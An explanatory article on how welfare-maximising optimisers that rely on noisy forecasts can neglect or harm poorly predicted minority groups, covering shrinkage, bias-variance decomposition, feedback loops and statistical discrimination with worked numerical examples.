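# Aggregate welfare optimisation and poorly predicted minority groups

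## What does it mean to maximise total welfare on the basis of forecasts?

Aggregate welfare optimisation means choosing the available action that produces the most total well-being for the people it affects. Economists have studied the idea since the nineteenth century, and it shapes much of cost-benefit analysis, medical rationing and aid policy. Programmers now write similar aims into software that helps decide who gets a loan or a place on a course. An "optimiser" is any planner that makes choices this way, whether a person, an agency or a program.

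An optimiser cannot observe in advance the well-being its actions will produce, so it relies on forecasts, which are usually more accurate for some people than for others. A group is poorly predicted if the forecast errors are larger for its members than for everyone else. Typical examples are small groups and groups with little coverage in official records. If the optimiser treats its forecasts as accurate, its mistakes can fall mostly on such a group while total welfare still looks high.

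### The true total and the forecast total

Number the people in a population from 1 to n, and write uᵢ(a) for how well person i's life goes if the optimiser takes action a. True aggregate welfare is then

W(a) = u₁(a) + u₂(a) + … + uₙ(a).

Dividing by n gives average welfare, which ranks actions in the same order as long as the population stays the same size. The formula only makes sense if well-being comes in amounts that one can compare between people, which some economists have denied. Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data*, describe summing individual scores as the standard approach in social science, while granting that it is a simplification. (The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known defence of summing expected well-being.)

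The optimiser has only a forecast, ûᵢ(a), of each person's welfare, uᵢ(a), so it picks the action â with the highest forecast total, Ŵ(a) = û₁(a) + … + ûₙ(a). If a\* is the action with the highest actual total, then W(a\*) − W(â) is the total welfare that the population loses because of forecasting errors.

*Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (Chen and Hooker, 2022) describes the procedure for mortgage lending. A model is first trained on past data, for accuracy alone, to forecast each applicant's chance of repaying. The lender then multiplies that chance by the size of the loan to get the applicant's expected benefit, and sets all the loans to maximise a welfare function within its budget. The welfare function is used only at this second step, after training has determined whose repayment the model forecasts well. The paper also describes an alternative that includes the welfare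 function in training.

### How a group's size becomes its weight

Take a population of 1,000 people, 900 in a majority and 100 in a minority. Average welfare is

0.9 × (majority average) + 0.1 × (minority average).

If the majority is nine times as large as the minority, a gain of one point for each majority member outweighs any loss of less than nine points for each minority member. This is true even when everyone's welfare counts equally.

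The same arithmetic applies to the scores used to judge forecasts. If the minority is 10% of the population, a forecaster who is right about 95% of the majority and 50% of the minority is right 90.5% of the time overall. *Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) reports a wider gap in real data. It tested a tool that guesses race from surnames, using North Carolina voters who had stated their own race. The tool was right for 95.7% of White voters and 16.6% of Black voters. Its overall accuracy was 63.5% in a sample with equal numbers of White, Black and Hispanic voters and somewhat fewer Asian voters. Reweighting the sample to match the US population raised that figure to 80.1%, because Black voters made up less of the average, although the tool was no better at recognising them.

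Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) show in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* that accuracy is a special case of a welfare function. They write welfare as the population average of w(x) × u(x, y; π), where x is what the planner knows about a person, y is the outcome to predict, π is the policy, u is the person's utility and w is the weight the planner gives it. If everyone's utility is 1 when the prediction about them is correct and 0 when it is wrong, and every weight is 1, the average is the share of correct predictions. Anyone who trains a model for accuracy is therefore maximising a welfare function that counts each correct prediction equally, whether or not they think of it that way.

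Accuracy is an odd thing to maximise in many settings. Rosenfeld and Xu imagine a school that trains a model to predict which students extra tuition would help pass an exit exam. Plain accuracy counts a student rightly turned away as much as a student rightly helped, however much either would gain from passing. Weighting them equally is also a choice about distribution, even if nobody made it deliberately.

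Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, state the more general task, which they call the Planner's Problem: maximise w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ within a budget, where the weights add up to 1. Setting every weight to 1/n gives the ordinary average. Putting all the weight on the worst-off person gives the rule that economists associate with the philosopher John Rawls. A planner who wanted the two groups of the example to count equally would give each majority member 1/1,800 and each minority member 1/200. (Prioritarians, who hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, let the importance of a gain depend on how well off the person is.)

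For any set of decisions that an error-minimising classifier produces, Hu and Chen also derive welfare weights under which a planner would have made the same decisions. If more of the good always helps a person, but by a diminishing amount, that person's implied weight is inversely proportional to the benefit they would get from slightly more of it. These weights describe the decisions but are poor evidence of anyone's motives. An optimiser that gives everyone equal weight but forecasts half the true benefit for minority members will make the same choices as one that forecasts perfectly but gives those benefits half weight, so an observer could not tell from the allocation alone which optimiser produced it.

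### How people are doing, and what would help them

Two different things can be forecast badly: how well off a person is, and what an action would do for that person. Write uᵢ(0) for person i's well-being if the optimiser does nothing, and Δᵢ(a) = uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(0) for the effect of action a. Then

W(a) = [sum of all uᵢ(0)] + [sum of all Δᵢ(a)].

The first bracket is the same whatever the optimiser does. So a mistake about how well off people are can change an equal-weight optimiser's choice only if it also leads to a mistake about effects.

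In practice, how well off people are also matters, for two reasons. Planners usually record income or consumption, and an extra dollar tends to do more for someone who has few dollars. Planners also use how badly off someone is as a stand-in for how much help would benefit them, assuming that the worst off will gain most.

The most deprived people may not be the ones who would gain most from help. In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022) studied a cash-transfer programme in rural Kenya, using data on 4,749 eligible households. They forecast what each household would consume without the money and how much the money would raise its consumption. They then compared the most deprived half with the half that would gain most (a household could be in both). Without the money, consumption per head was 45% lower in the deprived half than in the high-gain half,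 but the effect of the money was 64% larger in the high-gain half. The version published in 2025 concludes that choosing households by deprivation alone is unattractive in this setting unless the planner's preferences are extremely redistributive.

Effects are also harder to forecast, because nobody can be observed both with and without the action. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes a model that predicted the duration of US unemployment insurance claims better than earlier models, but whose predictions were generally unrelated to who benefited from the programme. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) reports that selecting people by risk tends to beat selecting them at random, and that selecting them by effect could do much better if planners could estimate effects more accurately. In the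 Kenyan data, ordinary regression picked households that gained substantially less than those the specialised method picked, mainly because it overestimated their gains.

### Bias, noise and what to do about them

Bias is error that pushes estimates too high or too low on average. A survey is biased if it misses a hardship common in the minority and so rates every member two points too high. Noise is error that varies between people but averages out to zero, as when a survey rates half the minority two points too high and the other half two points too low. Across the 100 minority members, the biased survey overstates the group's total by 200 points, while the noisy one gives the correct total. The noisy survey can still lead the optimiser to choose wrongly between individuals.

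The simplest way to act on forecasts is the plug-in rule, which treats each forecast as exact. If a course has one place left, and the forecast gain is three points for Ana and two for Ben, Ana gets it, however uncertain her forecast is. Rolf and colleagues analyse a version that selects everyone whose forecast benefit is zero or more. They prove that the loss in average welfare, compared with perfect knowledge, is at most the average size of the forecasting error. The loss within a group can be much larger than this average. Suppose a minority makes up a tenth of the population, and forecasts are perfect for the majority but wrong by two points for each minority member. The loss is then at most 0.2 points per person across the population, but it could be as much as two points per person within the minority.

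*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) identifies another weakness of the plug-in rule. The option with the highest forecast tends to be one whose value was overestimated, so on average it turns out to be worth less than forecast, even when each forecast is unbiased. Suppose two programmes are each worth 5, and each forecast is independently 4 or 6 with equal chance. The higher forecast is 6 three times in four, so it averages 5.5, but the chosen programme is worth only 5.

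Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust the forecasts by Bayesian methods, and the usual form of this is the shrunk forecast, which pulls each raw forecast towards the average in proportion to its unreliability:

shrunk forecast = λ × (raw forecast) + (1 − λ) × (average), with λ = S / (S + N).

Here S is the variance of the true values across people and N is the variance of the noise. If the average is 5 and S equals N, then λ is one half and a raw forecast of 9 becomes 7.

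Hull and Kolesár (2026), in *Shrink Responsibly*, apply the formula to estimates of how much each school in a North Carolina district raises its pupils' test scores. They estimate that shrinking cut the mean squared error by 24% for elementary schools, where the average λ was about 0.81, and by 55% for middle schools, where a few estimates were very noisy. Although shrinking improves the estimates on average, they point out that it makes the estimate worse for a school that really is exceptional. When λ is one half, that means any school more than about 1.7 standard deviations from the mean. They prove that the average improves if the exceptional schools are not also the least precisely measured, or if no school is too far from the mean. The first condition appears to fail in the district's middle schools, where the estimates for low performers were noisier.

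Forecasts are calibrated if, among people with the same forecast, the average outcome matches it. For example, people with a forecast gain of three points should gain three points on average. Unbiased but noisy forecasts are usually not calibrated, because the people with the highest raw forecasts include many whose gains were overestimated. Shrinking the forecasts corrects for this if the model behind the shrinkage is right. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) proves that a decision maker can act on calibrated forecasts as if they were correct, whatever the decision. Simeone (2026) notes in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* that this is the best way to use those forecasts on average, but is not guaranteed to be best in each case.

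A forecast can be calibrated and contain almost no information. A forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) describes a slightly miscalibrated rival that is better at telling wet days from dry ones and serves every decision maker at least as well. Forecasts for a minority group can be uninformative in the same way. Suppose a treatment would give 50 of the 100 minority members four points each and take six points from each of the other 50. The average effect is −1. A forecast of −1 for each member is calibrated, and an optimiser that relies on it treats none of them, so 50 people each miss a gain of four points. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) gives the example of redlining, the now illegal practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods. A lender can give good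 and bad risks in a group the same average score and still be calibrated.

### Neglect, harm and correctly forecast loss

A poorly predicted group can lose out in more than one way. In the table, the optimiser's forecasts are correct for the majority but may be wrong for the minority.

| Action | Effect on each majority member | True effect on each minority member | Forecast effect on each minority member | Forecast total | True total |
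|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | 0 | 0 | +900 | +900 |
| B | 0 | +12 | +6 | +600 | +1,200 |
| C | +1 | −12 | −2 | +700 | −300 |
| D | +1 | −5 | −5 | +400 | +400 |

Suppose first that the budget covers either A or B. The optimiser picks A, though B would have done more good. This is neglect, because the minority goes without help that a fully informed optimiser would have given it, but it is no worse off than if the optimiser had done nothing.

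Now suppose the choice is between C and doing nothing. The optimiser chooses C and harms the minority, leaving each member 12 points worse off than if the optimiser had done nothing. True total welfare also falls, although the optimiser forecast a gain of 700.

If D is the only alternative to doing nothing, the optimiser again goes ahead and the minority again loses, but every forecast is correct. Better data would not change the decision, because the total does rise. Anyone who objects to D must object either to the equal weights or to adding up gains and losses across people. Under weights that make the two groups count equally, D scores −2 and the planner rejects it.

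Real cases can combine a forecasting error with a loss of this last kind. If C had lowered each minority member's welfare by eight points, against the same forecast of two, the forecast would still have been badly wrong, but the true total would have been +100 and a perfectly informed optimiser would also have chosen C. An error is to blame only if the optimiser would have chosen differently given the true effects. The line between neglect and harm depends on what counts as doing nothing. An agency harms patients if it closes their clinic but at most neglects them if it never opened one, even though they may be equally ill in both cases.

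## Why are small groups predicted less accurately?

The forecasts for the minority in the previous section's table were wrong by assumption. Real forecasts go wrong for several reasons, and a group's size is only one of them. The reason matters because collecting more data removes only some kinds of error.

### What makes up a group's error

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a group's average error into three parts. For squared errors the split is

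group error = squared bias + variance + irreducible noise.

Imagine training the same model many times, each time on a fresh sample of people. Bias is the distance between its average forecast and the best forecast that the recorded information allows. Variance is how much its forecasts differ from one sample to the next. Irreducible noise is the variation in outcomes that the recorded information cannot explain, so even the best possible model would leave it in place. (The previous section used "noise" for any scattered error, which includes variance.)

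Suppose the best possible forecast for the members of a minority is 5, and their outcomes vary around it with a variance of 4. A model's forecasts for them average 6 across training samples, with a variance of 3. Its expected squared error is 8, the sum of the squared bias (1), the variance of the forecasts (3) and the noise in the outcomes (4). Twice as much data would roughly halve the variance of the forecasts and bring the error down to 6.5, but no amount of data would bring it below 5, because the bias and the noise would remain. Removing the bias requires a model that can fit the group better, and reducing the noise requires new information about its members.

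The gap in error between two groups is the sum of their differences in bias, variance and noise. Chen and colleagues prove that if irreducible noise differs between the groups, no model can equalise their errors unless it gets more information or predicts one group less accurately than it could. Researchers can estimate variance by retraining a model on resampled data, but bias and noise are harder to measure because, as *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out, both depend on the best possible model, which is usually unknown.

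### Few data

If a survey estimates a group's average from n members, and individual values have standard deviation σ, the estimate has a standard error (roughly, its typical distance from the truth) of σ/√n. With σ = 3, a sample of 900 majority members gives a standard error of 0.1, and a sample of 100 minority members gives 0.3. Halving the minority group's standard error would take a sample of 400. Because of this sampling error, the US Census Bureau (2020) publishes a margin of error with every estimate from its American Community Survey. It designed the survey to be reliable for small areas, but a small group spread across the country may still have few respondents. The Bureau's *Reliability of ACS 5-Year Estimates of Race Groups* responds to users who doubted the figures for small populations, and examines almost 300 characteristics for groups that include American Indian and Alaska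 Native tribal groupings.

Sample size usually affects forecasts for individuals less than it affects estimates of a group's average. An ordinary regression with k coefficients, fitted to n people, adds about kσ²/n to the squared error, where σ² is the variation it cannot explain. With 20 coefficients and σ² = 9, separate regressions would have expected squared errors of about 9.2 for the majority and 10.8 for the minority. The estimate of the minority's average is three times as uncertain as the majority's, but the expected squared error of forecasts for its individual members is only about 17% higher.

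A model trained on everyone can also use the majority's data to forecast for the minority. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, describe a group's error as roughly

A / (group's own sample size)ᵖ + B / (total sample size)^q + C,

where A, B and C are constants that can differ between groups, and p and q set how quickly error falls. C is the error that would remain with unlimited data. If A is small, the group gains little from having more of its own members in the data, because other people's data serve almost as well. Training a separate model for each group gives up the benefit of the shared data. When Chen and colleagues tried separate models, errors rose for both groups.

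Chen and colleagues also estimated how much some real gaps in accuracy would shrink with more data. Their model, trained on US census data, predicted who earned over $50,000 and missed high earners more often among women than among men. The difference in miss rates fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, but the fitted curve suggests that about four percentage points would remain with unlimited data. In another test, they predicted book ratings from the text of reviews. The mean squared error was 0.358 for female authors and 0.224 for male authors, and the researchers estimate that more data on the less represented gender could eliminate this gap.

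In two experiments from 2025, researchers directly changed a group's share of the training data, and this often mattered surprisingly little. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) further trained models for reading medical images and spotting toxic comments on datasets of fixed size in which a group made up from 0% to 100% of the data. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate for older patients whether or not the further training included them. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if the further training left them out. A group's rarity in the original data did not reliably predict how much it would gain from more data. The difference between the model's internal representations of the two groups was a better predictor. All the models had already been trained on some data from every group, so the experiment does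 not show what happens when a group is entirely absent from a model's training.

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, removed every member of the disadvantaged group from the training data in eight tests on standard research datasets. They compared groups by the share of actual positives (high earners, for example, or patients with a disease) that a model found. The removal widened the gap between groups significantly in two tests, narrowed it significantly in one, and made no significant difference in the other five. The gap probably didn't widen more often because the same inputs predicted the outcome in much the same way for both groups, so the remaining data were good enough.

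### One rule for groups that need different ones

Size matters much more when the groups differ and the model cannot tell them apart. Suppose the true value is 0 for the 90% of people in a majority and 1 for the 10% in a minority, and a model must give everyone the same forecast, m. Average-loss training, which fits a model by minimising its mean error over all the data, chooses the m that minimises

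0.9 × m² + 0.1 × (1 − m)².

The average squared error is lowest at m = 0.1, where its slope, 1.8m − 0.2(1 − m), equals zero. The squared error is then 0.01 for each majority member and 0.81 for each minority member, which is 81 times as much. The average over everyone is 0.09. A forecast of 0.5 would give members of both groups a squared error of 0.25, which makes the average nearly three times as high.

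Adding a million people in the same proportions would leave the forecast at 0.1, because the minority's error here is all bias. If the minority's share is s, the single forecast that minimises squared error is s, and the minority's squared error is ((1 − s)/s)² times the majority's. At a share of 1%, it is 9,801 times as large. Minimising absolute error would be worse for the minority, because the best forecast would then be the median, 0, and the minority would have no influence on it. Giving the model each person's group would remove the problem, because it could then forecast 0 for the majority and 1 for the minority.

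Most large models are trained through many small adjustments, each in the direction that reduces average loss. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a paper on automated scoring of English learners' work, shows that a group's contribution to each adjustment is proportional to its share of the sample. In the example, if m starts at 0.5, the majority pulls it down nine times as hard as the minority pulls it up. As m falls, the majority's errors shrink and the minority's grow, until the two pulls balance at 0.1.

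Even a model flexible enough to fit both groups may fit only the majority for a long time during training. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on a majority alone, and then on a full dataset in which the minority made up about 3%. The classifier needed an average of 469 further passes through the data to reach a solution that reflected both groups, although the two solutions' parameters differed by only about 0.6%. They also prove that such solutions lie close together when the minority contributes little to the total loss. The adjustments needed to move from one to the other are then tiny, so a developer who stops training when average error seems to have levelled off may have a model that fits only the majority.

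Forecasts of well-being can apply one pattern to populations it doesn't fit. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) gave four language models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, personal details of 64,000 survey respondents in 64 countries and asked the models to predict each person's life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10. In the survey, satisfaction rose more steeply with income in less developed countries. The models predicted nearly the same slope everywhere, which was too shallow for those countries and too steep for richer ones.

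The models' errors were also larger in countries with lower incomes and less internet use. Pataranutaporn and colleagues attribute this partly to how little text from those countries the models had trained on, though the comparison cannot separate the effect of scarce text from that of other differences between countries. Errors were largest for people who rated their satisfaction at 4 or below. This problem is only partly specific to language models, since ordinary regressions fitted to the survey also predicted these people less accurately.

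### Inputs that carry less information

Irreducible noise can differ between groups because the same measurements are less accurate for one of them. Suppose a clinic's reading equals a patient's true health plus a random measurement error. True health has a variance S of 4 among both rich and poor patients, but the measurement error has a variance N of 1 for the rich and 4 for the poor. The best forecast is the shrunk forecast from the previous section, with λ equal to 0.8 for rich patients and 0.5 for poor ones. Its expected squared error is S × N / (S + N), which is 0.8 for the rich and 2 for the poor. Enrolling more poor patients would not help, because the error comes from each patient's own reading. Taking a second, independent reading of each poor patient would cut the expected squared error for the poor to about 1.3.

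Liang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithm Design*, call inputs "group-skewed" when even the algorithm that works best for one group is less accurate for that group than for the other. They suggest this can happen when hospitals record the health of low-income patients less accurately. They found that one of the two healthcare datasets they examined was group-skewed.

In consumer lending, *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) estimates that the random error in credit scores has a standard deviation about twice as high for minority consumers as for others. According to its model, this difference accounts for roughly half of the gaps between the groups in access to credit and in how well lenders allocate it. Most of the difference comes from the data in credit reports rather than the scoring algorithms, so a better algorithm might do little to reduce it.

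A larger group can also be harder to predict. Men outnumber women in the census data that Chen and colleagues used, yet the model made more errors about men. One of their methods estimated the irreducible error rate at 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women. The pattern was different among managers and executives, where the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded information may explain men's pay better than women's in those jobs.

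Some differences in accuracy would remain even with perfect measurement and unlimited data. If everyone in one group has a 5% chance of falling ill and everyone in another has a 40% chance, the best yes-or-no forecast is "no" for all of them, which is wrong for 5% of the first group and 40% of the second. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that the best possible models generally perform unequally when groups differ in their circumstances. An accuracy gap alone is therefore weak evidence that a model is badly built.

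### Outcomes that are wrong or missing

The split into bias, variance and noise assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct, but often they are not. Ceccon and colleagues give the examples of arrest records, which reflect where police patrol as well as where crime happens, and medical records, which miss illness among people who get poor care or struggle to reach a doctor.

Suppose 30% of a group have a disease but doctors diagnose only 20%. A model trained on the diagnoses will forecast a rate of 20%, which matches the records but is ten points too low. More records of the same kind would only make the wrong figure more precise. Testing the model on other patients from the same clinics would not reveal the error either. As Pfohl and colleagues point out, nobody can detect this kind of error from the data without knowing something about how the records came to be wrong.

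Ceccon and colleagues tested the effect of bad records by relabelling some of the disadvantaged group's positive cases as negative in the training data. In the census data, relabelling a fifth of the high-earning women widened the gap in detection rates between men and women from 8 to 21 percentage points, the same gap that removing every woman from the training data had produced. In a set of chest X-rays, relabelling a fifth of the women with a disease widened the gap from 1 point to 9, and relabelling all of them widened it to 48.

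The effect was much weaker in two datasets whose inputs revealed little about who belonged to which group. A model can learn to underestimate one group alone when the inputs clearly indicate membership, but otherwise it spreads the underestimate over everybody. In six of the eight tests, once a fifth of the labels were wrong, leaving the disadvantaged group out of the training data gave a smaller gap than including it, though most of these differences were small compared with the variation between training runs.

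### Feedback

Poor forecasts can also reduce the data available for later ones. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model a service, such as a speech recogniser, whose owner keeps retraining it on its users' data. Each round has the same steps:

1. The owner trains the model on the current users, minimising average loss.
2. Each group g experiences an average error, R.
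3. A fraction ν(R) of the group stays, and this fraction is smaller when the error is larger.
4. A fixed number of new users, b, joins the group.

The group's expected size in the next round is then

next size = current size × ν(R) + b,

and the owner retrains on the new mix of users.

In a simple example, every member of one group has the value −1 and every member of the other has the value +1. The model gives everyone the same forecast, and its loss is the squared error. The fraction of each group that stays each round is e^(−R), where R is the group's error. If the groups are equally large, the best forecast is 0, both groups have an error of 1, and about 37% of users stay. With 1,000 users in each group, 632 newcomers per group replace those who leave. This starting point is fair, and it would last if nothing disturbed it.

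Now suppose that, by chance, the groups have 1,010 and 990 users. The forecast moves to 0.01, toward the larger group's value. The larger group's error falls to about 0.98 and the smaller group's rises to about 1.02, so a slightly higher share of the larger group stays, and the next round has about 1,011 and 989 users. Each round multiplies a small imbalance by 3/e, or about 1.10. The imbalance keeps growing, and the forecast approaches the larger group's value.

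Hashimoto and colleagues derive a general condition for this. A fair point with equal groups is unstable if

sensitivity of errors to the mix of users > number of groups × (1 − ν) / |ν′|,

where ν′ is the rate at which the fraction that stays changes with error. In the example the left side is 4 and the right side is 2(e − 1), or about 3.4, so the fair point is unstable.

The result depends on how people behave. The right side is larger when more users leave each round, because equal numbers of newcomers join each group and restore the balance. If the fraction that stays were e^(−2R), the right side would be about 6.4 and a small imbalance would die out. If the model minimises absolute error, a small imbalance cannot die out this way, because the forecast jumps to the larger group's value as soon as the groups differ in size.

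Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated a classifier that began with high accuracy for two equally large groups. In most runs, one group's accuracy fell quickly after about 300 rounds. This evidence comes from a model and a simulation, both of which assume that people leave only because of their own group's errors. *How Costly is Noise?* raises the possibility of a similar loop in lending, in which people with imprecise scores get less credit and so build up less of the history that would make their scores precise.

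### Small groups with accurate forecasts

Small groups can be predicted more accurately than large ones. Chen and colleagues predicted deaths among 25,879 intensive care patients from notes staff wrote during each patient's first 48 hours. Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4% of the total, had the lowest error of the five ethnic groups, lower than white patients, who made up 71%. Hispanic and Black patients had very different error rates, although about 10% to 11% of each group died.

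*Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) predicts how people with different backgrounds will judge whether a comment is toxic. Its predictions were more accurate for transgender people than for everyone else, with F1 scores of 0.904 and 0.637 respectively. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The paper cautions against drawing strong conclusions from this difference, because the test included very few transgender people and because members of a group may react distinctively to comments that attack it.

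Small test samples can also make a real gap hard to detect. If a model is right about 80% of a group's members, a test on 25 of them estimates that rate with a standard error of eight percentage points, compared with 0.8 points for a test on 2,500. In *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025), one model for reading heart scans appeared more accurate for White patients than for Black or Asian patients, but there were too few Black and Asian patients to establish whether the difference was real.

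The groups with the worst forecasts may be ones nobody thought to check. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) searched chest X-rays for groups in which a model was poor at detecting enlarged hearts, without relying on the usual categories. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the 17 groups it found, perhaps partly because the condition was more common in some than in others. The largest gap between a group and the remaining images was 26 percentage points. A search like this will find some poorly predicted groups by chance, but the differences in accuracy were statistically significant for 8 of the 17, and the gaps were larger than those between groups defined by the information on file.

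## Does an optimiser give a poorly predicted group too little or too much?

An optimiser can do either, depending on how it uses its forecasts. When help is scarce, an optimiser that uses noisy forecasts without adjusting them tends to select too many people from a poorly predicted group, because large errors push some of the group's forecasts to the top of the list. If it instead shrinks each forecast towards the average in proportion to the forecast's unreliability, it tends to select too few, because the group's shrunk forecasts rarely rise far above the average. Either can happen even if the forecasts are unbiased and the groups would gain equally from help.

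### Two ways to rank the same people

Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2021), in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit and Differential Variance*, study a decision maker who has places for a fixed share of candidates and wants to fill them with the most valuable ones. The decision maker sees only an estimate of each candidate's value:

estimate = true value + noise.

The noise averages zero in both groups but varies more in one. For example, a university may find it harder to judge applicants from foreign schools, and a company that has rarely hired women as executives may judge female candidates less precisely than male ones. In the simplest version of the model, true values have the same normal distribution in both groups.

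The decision maker can rank candidates in two ways. Raw ranking selects the highest estimates and ignores group membership. Shrunk ranking first shrinks each estimate according to the amount of noise in the candidate's group, then selects the highest resulting forecasts. Emelianov and colleagues prove that when there are places for fewer than half of the candidates, raw ranking selects a larger share of the noisy group than of the other group, and shrunk ranking selects a smaller share. When there are places for more than half, both results reverse. At exactly half, both rules select equal shares of the two groups.

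How many places a group gets depends on how widely its forecasts spread. If true values have variance S and the noise has variance N, raw estimates have variance S + N, which rises with noise, while shrunk forecasts have variance S²/(S + N), which falls with noise. The group with the wider spread has more members above the cutoff when places are few, because the cutoff is then above the average, and more members below it when places are plentiful, because the cutoff is then below the average.

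### A worked example

The example again has 1,000 people, 900 in a majority and 100 in a minority. A treatment's true gains are normally distributed with a mean of 10 points and a standard deviation of 4 in both groups. Treating someone reduces welfare elsewhere by 15 points, so an optimiser with full information would treat everyone who would gain more than 15. The noise in the estimates has a standard deviation of 2 for the majority and 8 for the minority. The weight on the raw estimate, λ, is therefore 16/(16 + 4) = 0.8 for the majority and 16/(16 + 64) = 0.2 for the minority.

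| Basis for decisions | Share of majority helped | Share of minority helped | Average gain of minority members helped | Total gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 10.6% | 10.6% | 16.9 | 202 |
| Shrunk forecasts | 8.1% | 0.26% | 15.5 | 119 |
| Raw estimates | 13.2% | 28.8% | 12.1 | 12 |

With shrunk forecasts, a majority member needs a raw estimate above 16.25 to qualify, and a minority member needs one above 35. Hardly anyone in the minority gets such an estimate. About 99% of the minority members who would gain more than the treatment costs go without it. This is neglect, although the optimiser has made the best possible use of what it knows about each of them. (Whether it is also unjust is a separate question.)

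With raw estimates, the optimiser reaches about 59% of those same people. But roughly four in five of the minority members it treats gain less than the treatment's cost of 15, and the average gain among all the minority members treated is 12.1. Treating them produces a net loss of 83 points, which cancels most of the 95-point net gain from treating the majority. The minority benefits from these mistakes at the expense of whoever bears the cost of the treatment, gaining about 349 points in total, compared with 179 under full information.

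If the treatment cost 5 points instead of 15, most people would be worth treating and the pattern would reverse. With full information, the optimiser would treat 89.4% of each group. With shrunk forecasts, it would treat 91.9% of the majority and 99.7% of the minority, because the forecasts would barely distinguish the minority members who should be left out. With raw estimates, it would treat 86.8% of the majority and only 71.2% of the minority. A poorly predicted group can therefore do well when an optimiser using shrunk forecasts hands out something cheap, such as a vaccine, and badly when it hands out something expensive.

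### What the optimiser has to know

Shrunk ranking requires the optimiser to know who belongs to which group and how noisy each group's estimates are. Some decision makers lack this information, and others may not use it. Emelianov and colleagues give the example of college admission by standardised test, which raw ranking naturally describes. They consider shrunk ranking more relevant where a group's estimates are noisy because there is little data about it.

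Shrinking everyone's estimate by the same amount does not solve the problem, because it leaves the order of candidates unchanged. In the example, an optimiser without data on group membership would get the most accurate linear forecast by using a λ of about 0.62 for everybody. It would then help 3.5% of the majority and 18.2% of the minority, and the minority members it helped would still gain less than the treatment costs (12.6 points on average).

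A model can also learn to shrink its forecasts without an explicit instruction to do so. If training minimises average squared error, and the model has group membership as an input and plenty of data, it will learn to rely less on the noisier group's measurements. An optimiser that uses these forecasts without adjustment follows the plug-in rule but makes the same choices as shrunk ranking. The plug-in rule over-selects a noisy group only if the forecasts don't already account for the noise.

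The result also depends on which average the optimiser shrinks its estimates towards. Suppose the minority's true gains average 14 rather than 10, with the same standard deviation, so that full information would let the optimiser help 40% of the minority's members. The optimiser helps 28.8% of them if it shrinks minority estimates towards 14, but only 0.9% if it wrongly shrinks them towards the majority's average of 10. Avoiding this error requires a good estimate of the minority's average, which is harder to get from a small sample.

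A difference between the groups' average gains also moves the point at which the results reverse. If the minority's average gain is 14, the majority's is 10, and the optimiser shrinks each group's estimates towards that group's true average, the general formula of Emelianov and colleagues implies that ranking by these estimates selects a smaller share of the minority than of the majority only when there are places for fewer than about 1.3% of candidates. With more places, it selects a larger share of the minority. Shrinkage therefore does not necessarily disadvantage a group with noisy estimates if its members have more to gain on average.

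### Where the idea came from

The economist Edmund Phelps introduced the basic model in *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (1972). An employer sees a worker's test score and pays a wage equal to the worker's predicted skill, a shrunk forecast that pulls the score towards the average of the worker's own group. Emelianov and colleagues credit Phelps with the case in which only the precision of the test differs between the groups. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, instead say that for most of the paper Phelps assumed that the test had equally large errors for Black and white workers and that skill varied more among Black workers, which makes the test more reliable for Black workers. Phelps also assumed a lower average skill among Black workers.

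Aigner and Cain found the assumption about reliability unappealing, partly because a common US college entrance test predicted the grades of Black students less reliably. They therefore studied the case where both groups have the same average skill but an employer's test is less reliable for Black workers. High-scoring Black workers then earn less than white workers with the same score, but low-scoring Black workers earn more. If employers hire everyone and pay them according to their predicted skill, the two groups have the same average pay.

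The differences no longer cancel if employers hire only people with high predicted skill. In an extreme example, the test is perfect for white workers and useless for Black workers, and employers hire only those whose predicted skill is above average. Half of the white workers get jobs and none of the Black workers do, even though the two groups have the same distribution of skill. Aigner and Cain thought this version described college admissions better than the labour market, and they doubted that statistical theories explained most discrimination in pay. An optimiser that hands out scarce help resembles college admissions more closely, because people below its cutoff get nothing.

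They also considered employers who dislike uncertainty and value a worker at

predicted skill − k × (variance that remains after the test),

where k measures the dislike. In the treatment example, the remaining variance is 3.2 for the majority and 12.8 for the minority. If k were 0.25, the optimiser would deduct 0.8 points from each majority forecast and 3.2 from each minority forecast. It would help about 5% of the majority and roughly two in a million of the minority.

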